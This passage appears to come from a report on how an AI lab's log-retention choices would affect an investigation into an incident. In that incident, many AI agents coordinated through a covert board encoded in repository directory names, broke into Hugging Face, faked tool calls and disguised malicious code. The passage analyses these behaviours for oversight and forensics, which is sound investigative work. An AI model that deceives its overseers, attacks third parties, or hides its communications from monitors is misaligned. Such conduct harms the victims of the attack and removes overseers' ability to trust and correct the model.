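In the next table, "hashes alone" means the originals are gone, and the last two columns assume the lab deleted the full transcripts. Every column assumes the lab kept its job metadata but not the message board.

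| Question | Full retention | Hashes alone | 0.2% of transcripts | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | Yes | Yes, from metadata | Yes, from metadata | Yes, from metadata |
| What were their instructions? | Yes | No | Probably | Probably |
| What did they do, and in what order? | Mostly | No | Fragments | A rough outline |
| How did they reason? | Yes | No | For two or three agents | Unreliable |
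| Did they hide their actions? | Mostly | No | Probably not found | Unreliable |
| Did they work together? | Yes | No | Some signs of it | Probably |
| Did the evaluation contribute? | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

*Full retention* gives the best answers, though not complete ones. Agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, mostly as small tests, and container resets had erased some activity. If OpenAI had deleted transcripts after a week, by the alert of 19 July it would have lost those from the days when the agents set up the board and broke into Hugging Face.

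*Hashes alone* would show that certain records had existed. They would not have supported the match between stolen credentials, because a hash of a whole turn doesn't match a hash of a password within it. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign otherwise but couldn't confirm this independently. With the originals kept, a Merkle root sent to an outsider in July would have allowed that check.

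A 0.2% sample of transcripts, the rate Anthropic uses for some traffic, would probably include a few of the 1,200 agents. But it would have about a 25% chance of missing all 700 attackers and an 83% chance of missing all 96 transcripts with faked tool calls. Random sampling was more useful to METR for checking complete records. METR picked 100 messages from the board, searched the transcripts for their authors, and traced 93 to the exact action and six more to a likely agent. This is good evidence that few agents were missing.

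Summaries might well have left out the deception. METR's first search for deception missed the faked tool calls, but a later search of the same text found them. In another case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

Extracted fields would have been more useful for some questions. The agents wrote their messages as directory names in the software repository, so each message was part of the address the agent requested. A program that copied every address in full would have preserved much of the board in about a fortieth of the space the transcripts took. It would have missed the messages sent by background scripts and the agents' reasons for sending messages.

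Keeping the board would have improved the answers under every design. Even without transcripts, investigators could have used its 70,000 messages to find out who gave orders, when the attack began and which techniques spread. OpenAI could have kept these messages only because the agents left them in a service it controlled. The agents also exchanged a small amount of information through outside services, and OpenAI would have no copy of that.

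Logging the time of each action would have saved METR a lot of work. The transcripts didn't include these times, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent learned the time, such as by running a command that printed the date. In tests, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Recording an 8-byte time for every turn in the reference deployment would take 190 GB a year, or 0.1% of the size of the transcripts.

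Investigators sometimes need the model as well as the logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for earlier cases. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR couldn't run the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to its weights. Storing the weights of a 2 TB model in AWS's standard tier costs about $550 a year, so a lab could easily afford to keep every model its agents used for as long as it kept their transcripts.
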